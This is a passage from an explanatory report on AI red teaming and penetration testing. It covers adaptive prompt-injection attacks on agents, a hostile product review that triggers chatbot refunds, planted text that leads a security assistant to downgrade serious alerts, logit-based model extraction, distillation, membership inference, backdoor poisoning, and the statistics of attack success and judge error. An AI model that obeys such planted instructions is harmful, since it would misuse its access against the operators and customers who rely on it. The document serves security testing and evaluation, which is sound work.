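| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 2 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0 | 2 |

In total, 19 of 225 fixed attacks succeeded (8%), compared with 108 of 225 adapted ones (48%). The paper's text gives 7% and 47%, slightly below the totals from its tables. Every model did worse against adapted attacks, although the automated judge's errors made three models look safer.

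The fixed test would have given all three Llama models a perfect result. Lempinen and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to conversations that drifted from the story, so later messages no longer made sense. In many cases the script had stopped delivering the attack, so the models had not necessarily resisted it. The clinic's testers avoided this problem by first confirming that the software had retrieved the hostile leaflet.

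Each attack had one conversation in each version, so the gap does not come from giving the adaptive attacker more tries. But 25 scripts from one method are a small sample, and each was run only once per version, so chance may have affected the results. The results are good evidence that rigid scripts can fail for irrelevant reasons, and weaker evidence about how safe each model is.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

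Part of this work used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent completes office and travel tasks with simulated tools while reading text that may contain hostile instructions. The researchers compared AgentDojo's standard attack template with their own search on 80 cases. Without an added defence, the search raised the success rate from 30% to 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 75% against GPT-5 Mini. Against a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection, it raised the rate from 5% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect hostile text, did better than most defences, but the search still succeeded in 71% of cases when the filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

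This comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting the attack from the effect of trying more times, because the search could make up to 800 queries in each case while the fixed attack was a single template. Still, half of the search's successes against the undefended Gemini model took 13 queries or fewer. A real attacker can usually try more than once too, unless the system limits or detects repeated attempts.

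The results also do not cover systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. They point out that such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

Later experiments found similar weaknesses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. The attacker tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine combinations of defences, and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. When a filter in the application's own code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would not help the retailer if the attack caused a payment instead of a leak.

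The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The researchers used only 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would work in general.

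In *False Floors* (2026), an adaptive attacker that could choose one template for all five target models did no better than a fixed template, succeeding 70.2% of the time against 70.3%. Choosing a separate template for each model seemed to raise the rate by about ten points, but the gain was not consistent once the researchers matched the settings of the runs. This attacker could only pick from ready-made templates, while the successful ones in the other experiments could write new text. A vendor's claim to use "adaptive" attacks is therefore not very informative unless the vendor also explains what the attacker can change and how many attempts it gets.

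Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their systematic review that static, single-message tests substantially overestimate how well a defence would hold up in practice. They considered 4,340 records from 2022 to 2025 in five academic databases, and included only open-access work in English. Their main evidence for this conclusion is two preprints, one of which is the study by Nasr and colleagues, so the review should not count as independent confirmation of that study.

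### People and programs

Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tests and saving human experts for complex or new attacks. The evidence on whether automated tests or human experts are better has changed quickly.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and compared the results with those of their automated search in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. One or two hired testers are therefore unlikely to match the results of a large group.

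In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a public platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But people working by hand were sometimes much faster on challenges that needed a creative idea.

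The comparison is biased towards automation in two ways. Users chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled. The researchers also had to infer who was using a program, and they classed any session with over 1,000 requests as automated. This made the most persistent users more likely to be counted as automated, and persistence matters a great deal in these tests, where only about 2% of attempts succeeded but users eventually solved nearly half of the challenges they tried.

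A brief manual test could miss weaknesses that a larger public competition finds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In total, 8,648 of the attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a tester who made 50 attempts would find nothing 78% of the time.

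By July 2026, a model trained to write attacks had achieved a substantially higher average success rate than human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the model, which learned by competing against other models in training. The researchers removed the human attacks from the scenarios and had the model write its own. However, people had designed the scenarios, and the researchers acknowledge that humans may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

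An automated search can also settle into a narrow range of attacks. In the three training runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker model's success rate was above its starting level by round 12, but its attacks had become 37% to 39% less varied by one measure. There was no comparison group, so the cause is uncertain. *Attack Atlas* (2024) had earlier criticised PAIR and a similar method for producing attacks that lacked variety or strayed from the goal. A search that keeps finding the same weakness can have a high success rate and still miss others.

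People and programs therefore work well together. *Comparison requires valid measurement* still regards manual work as critical for finding new kinds of attack, and Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. At the retailer, a person might realise that strangers can reach the model through product reviews. A program could then try hundreds of wordings, and running a fixed list of the successful ones again after a repair would show whether the repair had stopped them.

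That list would need regular additions. An attack that works on one model can fail on another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but against none of the closed models. These attacks were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that successful attacks in an earlier competition transferred readily between models. Gray Swan, the company behind both competitions, now repeats such competitions instead of relying on one set of attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the company's prompt injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

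### The same searches under three names

None of these techniques is exclusive to one of the three services. Lempinen and colleagues treat "red teaming, or adversarial testing" as a single requirement in recent regulation, and describe existing tools as serving "penetration testing and red teaming". Nasr and colleagues call their competition red teaming, but a penetration tester could use the same attacks. The retailer therefore cannot identify the service it is buying by whether the company uses a list, a person or an attacker model.

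When the search stops depends on the tester's purpose. A tester who wants to prove that an attack is possible can stop at the first success, then explore what it leads to. One who wants to measure how often the model fails has to continue and record the failed attempts too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that some red teaming aims only to produce examples of bad behaviour, not to count them, so this difference does not separate penetration testing, adversarial testing and red teaming either.

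Adversarial testing typically doesn't examine how a model's behaviour would lead to real consequences. In the AVISE experiment, an attack counted as successful if the model wrote harmful instructions. AgentDojo goes further by checking whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, but its tools are simulated and the experimenters insert the hostile text directly into what the agent reads.

In the retailer's case, an adversarial test could find that 40% of hostile reviews make the model request a refund, even if the payment system would reject every request.

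## What counts as a successful penetration of a model

Whether that result counts as a penetration depends on what "penetration" means when nobody has broken into anything. In a conventional penetration test, the testers exploit a weakness and show the consequence, for example by reading a customer's file, gaining an administrator's rights or stopping a service.

An attack on a model meets this criterion most easily when it takes something the owner wants to keep secret, such as the model's parameters or training data.

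### Copying a model through its answers

In a model extraction test, the tester can aim for a copy with high accuracy, which does a task as well as the original, or one with high fidelity, which gives the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right, but makes its ten mistakes on different photographs, agrees with the original on only 80. That copy may be good enough for a thief who wants to sell a rival service, but one who wants to practice evasion attacks needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original.

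Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that nobody can recover a model exactly from its answers, and that making even a functionally equivalent copy can take too much computation to be practical. A contract that only requires testers to "extract the model" therefore sets an impossible goal. It should state how closely the copy must match the original, on which inputs, and within how many queries.

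Extracting part of a model can be much cheaper. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial language models. For each token it writes, a language model first calculates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The last layer turns this into a much longer list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden state, called the model's width, was a trade secret.

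An attacker can work out a model's width, the number of values in its hidden state, from its token scores. In a toy model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same two lists. An attacker might see the scores (1, 1, 3, 3, 4) after one prompt and (2, 1, 5, 4, 7) after another. A third prompt gives (3, 2, 8, 7, 11), which is the sum of the other two. Further prompts also give only weighted sums of those two lists, so the attacker concludes that the width is two.

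The real attack did the same with thousands of prompts, until the earlier lists of scores could generate any new one. The same data revealed the layer's parameters, though not exactly. In the toy case, the attacker can find two lists that generate all the others but cannot tell which two the model uses. The commercial interfaces returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could piece together a complete list over many queries.

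The table shows the costs for four of the five OpenAI models in the experiment.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

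Finding ada's width took fewer than two million queries, and recovering its last layer took fewer than 20 million. OpenAI, which had given permission for the attack, confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and did not try to recover the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models.

This was an authorised attack that exploited a weakness and disclosed confidential information, so it meets the classic criterion. But Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. A report on such a test should call it a successful penetration of low severity, since the attacker still could not run the model.

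OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack, either to prevent it or to make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop users from adjusting scores and reading probabilities in the same query, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that eight of 14 major vendors still returned token scores. The 2024 attack may not work on their models, because it also relied on adjusting the scores.

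### Distillation

Providers now worry more about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out among ordinary customers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes more generally that each query in an extraction attack can look plausible, so a provider has to look for suspicious patterns in traffic over time.

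OpenAI reported a more targeted campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The operators wanted the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models output this reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

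US security agencies treat such campaigns as attacks. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation and recommended countermeasures. The advisory shows that officials no longer require a break-in before they call something a security matter, though it does not settle whether distillation is penetration.

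The case for calling distillation penetration is stronger when the attacker obtains something the provider withholds, such as the model's protected reasoning. In plain distillation, every answer may be one the provider would sell to an honest customer, but the provider objects to the number of answers and what the buyer does with them. A tester could run a small imitation of a distillation campaign to check whether the provider notices, but this would test the provider's monitoring more than the model.

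Such findings can also go out of date quickly. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) notes that by August 2026 providers' countermeasures had made some of its results impossible to reproduce. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and providers can't easily count harvesting they don't detect.

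### Finding out what a model learned from

Membership inference also reveals a secret. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data has learned the diagnosis.

In the simplest method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the tester measures the model's loss on each candidate record. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the tester flags every record with a loss below some threshold, such as the average for training records. A method that takes more computation uses shadow models, which the tester trains as stand-ins for the target. The tester knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and can use these models to learn how a model's responses differ between training records and other records.

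The tester then needs to know how many of the flags are right. The true-positive rate is the share of members (records that were in the training data) that the attack flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 50 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only about a third of its flags are right. That is still a leak, because a flagged record is over 30 times as likely to be a member as one chosen at random.

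The same attack looks far better in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. With 1,000 of each, it flags 50 members and one non-member, so 98% of its flags are right. Its accuracy is only 52%, because it misses most of the members. A cruder attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an accuracy of 60% in this test, but among the 100,000 candidates it would flag 600 members and 39,600 others, making its flags almost useless. A report should therefore give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and the number of members a real attacker could expect among the candidates.

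The tester also has to show that membership reveals something. Proving that a well-known news article was in the training data may harm nobody.

A developer can get clearer evidence by adding easily recognised invented records, called canaries, to the training data and then looking for traces of them in the model's output. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. It caps the success of membership inference but does not protect the model's parameters from extraction.

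Model inversion is harder to judge because its output can look more revealing than it is. According to Vassilev and colleagues, inverting an image classifier produces pictures that resemble the training images but are not direct reconstructions of them. The tester should compare the result with real records and with what an attacker could have guessed without the model.

For text, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines extraction in a way that a tester could use as a criterion. The model's owner specifies the protected texts and a rule for exact or approximate matching. Extraction succeeds when some input makes the model produce a text that matches a protected one under that rule. If a hospital protected its patients' letters, a convincing letter that the model had made up would not count as a leak.

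### Tampering with training data

Testers normally try data poisoning on a separate training run to avoid damaging the real model. In a backdoor test, they add a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and give those images a false label. After training, they check how often the model assigns the false label to new images with the trigger. They also check that the model still classifies ordinary images correctly, because a developer would probably notice a general loss of accuracy.

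This shows what poisoned data could do, but the testers must also show how an outsider could get the data into the training set. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they describe involved systems that kept learning from new material. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. If the retailer regularly retrained a model on its customers' chats, any customer could try to poison it in a similar way.

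### Penetration as a failure of purpose

The product review attack doesn't steal a secret or change the model or the retailer's servers and accounts, and the refund tool works as designed. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf propose a criterion that would cover such cases.

They describe three layers. Computational resources include servers, passwords, data and the model's files. AI-governed behaviour is whatever the model produces or materially shapes, such as a classification, a recommendation or a call to a tool. Operational objectives are the results the system has to preserve even under attack, such as allowing only authorised people into a building. A conventional attacker usually reaches the objectives by taking over resources. With an AI system, an attacker can sometimes change the behaviour through an ordinary input, without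 compromising the resources.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore count an attack as a penetration if the attacker in the stated threat model could realistically make the AI behave in a way that defeats an operational objective. The tester has to demonstrate an influence path, which is a series of actions the imitated attacker could take to affect that behaviour. Stealing a password can be part of the path, so the definition includes conventional penetration.

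The idea has a precedent in computer security, where a "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. The retailer's chatbot becomes one when it uses its legitimate access to the refund tool on a stranger's behalf.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions into a company's network. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats, rates how serious each incident is and can update tickets. The test has six steps:

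1. The testers define the objective. Nobody may downgrade or close a serious incident, or fail to escalate it, without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. They list the behaviour that affects this objective, including the assistant's summaries, severity ratings and ticket updates.
3. They work out how the attacker could influence that behaviour. The attacker has no password and no access to the model, but the assistant reads things that intruders can write, such as web pages, file names and email headers.
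4. They decide what will count as failure. For example, the assistant might rate a serious incident too low, leave signs of an intrusion out of its summary, or recommend closing the case despite the evidence.
5. They give the assistant a serious alert without any hostile text, to confirm that it recommends escalation. Then they plant text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms, and run the same alert repeatedly.
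6. They report the whole chain from the attacker's access to the missed escalation, along with the model version, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and the number of successes.

The example is hypothetical, so it explains the method without showing how well it works. Its fourth step also has a weakness. The objective allows an analyst to close an incident when there is enough evidence, but the testers would record a violation as soon as the assistant wrongly recommended closing one, even though the analyst might reject that advice.

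Allahbakhsh and colleagues count behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure as a violation. They also point out that a human check is weak when the assistant decides what the human sees. Still, testers could find out whether a recommendation contributes to a failure by showing the assistant's misleading summaries to analysts and recording how many incidents they still escalate.

The method has five possible outcomes, which the table applies to the retailer.

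| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A hostile review makes the chatbot issue an unwarranted refund |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only if someone has switched off the refund limit |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The chatbot requests the refund, but the payment system rejects it |
| Non-security model failure | The chatbot misstates the returns policy to an ordinary customer |
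| No observed penetration | None of the hostile reviews in the test has any effect |

By these rules, a model that requests refunds in response to 40% of hostile reviews is susceptible, but nobody has penetrated the system if the payment system rejects every request. The finding still matters to the retailer because a later change to the payment system could turn the susceptibility into a penetration.

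### Penetration or mere error

The definition separates penetration from ordinary error fairly well, since a mistake that no attacker caused does not count. The run without hostile text helps testers tell the two apart, because if the security assistant missed the serious alert in that run too, they could not attribute a later miss to the planted text.

However, what counts as a penetration also depends on how the client words its objectives. If the retailer's objective were "the chatbot must always be helpful", almost any bad answer a tester provoked would count. If the only objective were to prevent unwarranted refunds, a leak of customers' addresses would not. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject vague objectives as untestable, but acknowledge that good ones are hard to write because they depend on the setting and involve value judgements. The client should agree the wording before the test,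 since a testing firm has an interest in reporting more penetrations.

A fixed list of objectives can also miss the unexpected capabilities that Weissman's method was designed to find. A client can reduce this problem by adding the general aims of computer security to the list: keeping data confidential, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping services available.

### A model without a deployment

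Allahbakhsh and colleagues apply the definition only to systems in which a model affects operational outcomes, and they want testers to assess the deployed system instead of the model in isolation. Read strictly, this means that an attack on a model nobody has put to use, such as one on a researcher's computer, doesn't count as a penetration, and "model penetration test" would be a misnomer for much of the work sold under that name.

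That reading is too strict for attacks that extract secrets. When a tester extracts confidential parameters or a patient's letter, the loss is complete as soon as the information leaves the model, whether or not the model has any tools. The only objective needed is that the information stay secret, and a developer can set that objective before it has any customers. The objective must fit the model, since nobody can steal parameters that the developer has already published.

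A test of the model alone can prove a penetration when the attack takes a secret, but it usually proves only behavioural susceptibility when the attack changes what the model does. A developer can require its model to ignore instructions planted in documents, and Vassilev and colleagues similarly describe an integrity violation as making a system "misperform against its intended objectives". But the consequences of obeying planted instructions depend on what a customer later connects to the model.

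### How far the definition reaches into red teaming

This definition counts behaviour as well as break-ins, but it does not cover all of AI red teaming because it requires an attacker. Microsoft's cases of the distressed user and the biased image generator would therefore not qualify. A security flaw in the image generator's server would qualify if an attacker could use it to defeat one of the system's objectives.

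Red teaming and penetration testing overlap heavily when there is an attacker. A red team that plants a hostile review and obtains a refund has produced a penetration finding, even if it was hired to do red teaming. Allahbakhsh and colleagues welcome this overlap and argue that the two practices should be connected, with red teaming contributing a wide range of scenarios and penetration testing its standards of evidence. They also want teams to combine knowledge of security, machine learning and the client's business.

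This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it makes "penetration" a result rather than a type of test. The retailer could buy a penetration test that finds only susceptibilities, or a red-team exercise that confirms a penetration.

### A jailbreak that yields only text

Suppose a tester persuades a model to write instructions for a crime, although its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The model has no tools and reveals nobody's data, so the text is the only result. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether this is a penetration.

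One argument for calling it a penetration is that the tester has defeated a protective measure, namely the developer's restriction. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks and give them their own goal, "misuse enablement", alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. An attacker achieves this goal by getting round the restriction, whatever kind of misuse it was meant to prevent. The definition by Allahbakhsh and colleagues can lead to the same conclusion, since an operational objective may be a strict rule about what the system must never do. If a developer has promised that its model will not explain how to make a weapon, a correct explanation is enough to break that promise.

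The argument against counting a harmful response as a penetration is that the tester has shown no consequence. The attacker gained no access, and no other user lost anything. Any instructions in the response may be wrong or just as easy to find with a web search. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that a harmful response alone is not necessarily penetration. Counting every forbidden sentence would also make reports less useful, because a client could not tell from the number of findings whether the tester had elicited insults or stolen a database.

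Text alone should generally not count as a successful penetration, because a penetration test is supposed to show a consequence. An exception is justified when the text itself is the harm the developer undertook to prevent, as with instructions for a crime. The tester should then show that the instructions are accurate and would help a criminal significantly more than what is easy to find elsewhere. Otherwise, the report should record a bypassed safeguard, which the developer may still want to repair.

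For most companies that rent a model, a bare jailbreak will be a susceptibility rather than a penetration. If a shopper gets a retailer's chatbot to write a crude poem, the retailer may be embarrassed, but the shopper has gained nothing. If the same kind of jailbreak makes the chatbot print another customer's address, the tester can report a penetration, even though the output is only text, because it breaches confidentiality.

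## Success rates, severity and retesting

When a penetration tester finds a missing access check on a web server, both the tester and the client can usually repeat the attack at will. But a language model normally generates each token partly at random, so the same hostile review may cause a refund in one conversation and not in the next. A single success shows that the attack can work but not how often, and a single failure is only weak evidence that it can't.

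In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want the report to include the attack's success rate or the conditions under which someone else can reproduce it. The retailer's report would record that three of 200 attempts obtained a refund, and would name the model version and settings, rather than just state that "an attacker can obtain a refund".

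### What 200 attempts can show

Three successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 1.5%, but with so few successes the true rate could be quite different. Testers can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for low rates. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

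where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. For three successes in 200, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The simplest textbook method gives −0.2% to 3.2%, and a negative success rate is impossible.

Even a 1.5% success rate can be dangerous because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. The chance is about 40% at the low end of the interval and 99% at the high end. The report should therefore estimate how many attempts the imitated attacker could make before someone noticed.

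Suppose instead that all 200 attempts fail. If the true success rate were 1.5%, this would happen with probability 0.985^200, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1.5% at 95% confidence. For n attempts with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often false. Suppose the testers tried ten reviews 20 times each, and one review caused all three refunds. That review works about 15% of the time, and the other nine may never work. An attacker who picks one of the ten at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of a refund, but an attacker who knows which review works is almost certain to get one. The interval is also too narrow for hostile reviews in general, because the testers tried only ten.

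The assumption can also fail if the system blocks an account after several suspicious messages, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed, or if the attacker learns from each failure. If the testers set the model to always choose the most likely token, repeating a prompt will mostly repeat the answer, so 200 repetitions provide little more evidence than one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If 458 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift tenfold towards the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift takes about 4,600 prompts, and 520 prompts with no harmful answer shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Fixed lists of prompts can therefore provide useful evidence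 about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

Using better attacks can help more than using more of them. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a vulnerable model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt makes the odds that the model is safe nine times higher. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would not help the tester tell which model they had. These success rates are invented, and testers rarely know the real ones in advance, but the example shows why a high success rate alone does not make a test informative.

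### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far also assume that the judge is always right. This is reasonable when a program checks whether the refund tool paid, but much less reasonable when a model decides whether an answer is harmful.

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

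true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it labels 10% of attempts as successes. The corrected success rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 attempts, there would be about 59 real successes, of which the judge correctly labels 53. It would also label 47 of the 941 failures as successes, so nearly half of the 100 reported successes would be false positives.

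The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because testers estimate the judge's accuracy from a sample labelled by people. With a sample of 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 10%. Ignoring the judge's mistakes would give an interval from 8.3% to 12.0%, which is much narrower and does not contain the corrected estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the interval more than running more attacks.

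Judges can also miss many successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated judge made of three evaluators against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. By the formula above, a judge with these error rates overstates true success rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. If 2% of attacks really succeeded, the measured rate would be 3.8%, but if 40% did, it would be about 32%. The judge missed 33% of the successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so one correction would not suit both.

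Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a tester makes 100 attempts and counts the attack as successful when the judge flags any of them, a judge with a specificity of 95% will almost certainly report success even if the model never fails. If there are only a few reported successes, the testers should read them all. They should also read a sample of the reported failures to find successes that the judge missed.

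### Why success rates often cannot be compared

A buyer can use success rates to choose between two models or two testing firms only if the rates measure the same thing.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded 89% of the time, and GCG, the token-replacement method, succeeded 31% of the time. These rates do not show which method is better, because Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request, using different settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG sampled only one. A request with just a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent answers 98% of the time.

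In a further experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests from another study, without a jailbreak. When they set the model to answer very randomly and took 50 answers to each request, at least one counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on this model. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak should clearly have to do better than simply repeating the request.

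Some of those requests were not harmful either. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The researchers found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Answering harmless requests worsens a model's score without making the model less safe.

The choice of judge can change the result even when the answers are identical. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models attacked with GCG. Depending on the judge, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. By the researchers' own labels, the rates were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

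Two of the judges suggested opposite conclusions:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation counted refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Changing the pass mark also changed the success rate. When one judge rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

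Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. One researcher did all the labelling in their experiment, so the human labels are a reference point and could be wrong. The judges' disagreement with one another is visible without those labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, widely used judges did little better than chance. One attack that relied on repeated sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the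 48 labelled successes were among the other 112. Judges seem fairly reliable on attacks that obviously failed, but much less reliable on the answers that determine a low success rate.

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model's answers, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second model's answers, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to assume that a correction worked out on one model also suits another.

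To compare two models, the retailer should have one firm test both with the same requests, number of attempts and success criterion, and check the judge separately on each model. It should not compare percentages from two vendors' brochures.

### How severe a finding is

Clients usually want a severity grade as well as a success rate, so they know what to repair first. For ordinary software, the grade is usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

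CVSS starts with a base score, which describes "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" according to CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. The base score has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest metrics in Rapid7's (2023) summary of version 4.0 are attack complexity (low or high) and attack requirements (none or present). A tester could use either one to record that an attack needs luck, but with only two values, neither can show whether the attack succeeds 1.5% or 40% of the time.

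An example from the older CVSS version 3.1 shows how coarse this is. Suppose anyone can post a review on the retailer's website, the attack requires a customer to ask about the product, and it seriously damages the integrity of the refund records but does no other harm. The base score is 6.5. If the tester rates the complexity as high because the attack often fails, the score drops to 5.3, whether the attack works once in three attempts or once in 300.

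*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores barely varied. It also points out that organisations can interpret the CVSS criteria differently and give the same vulnerability different scores.

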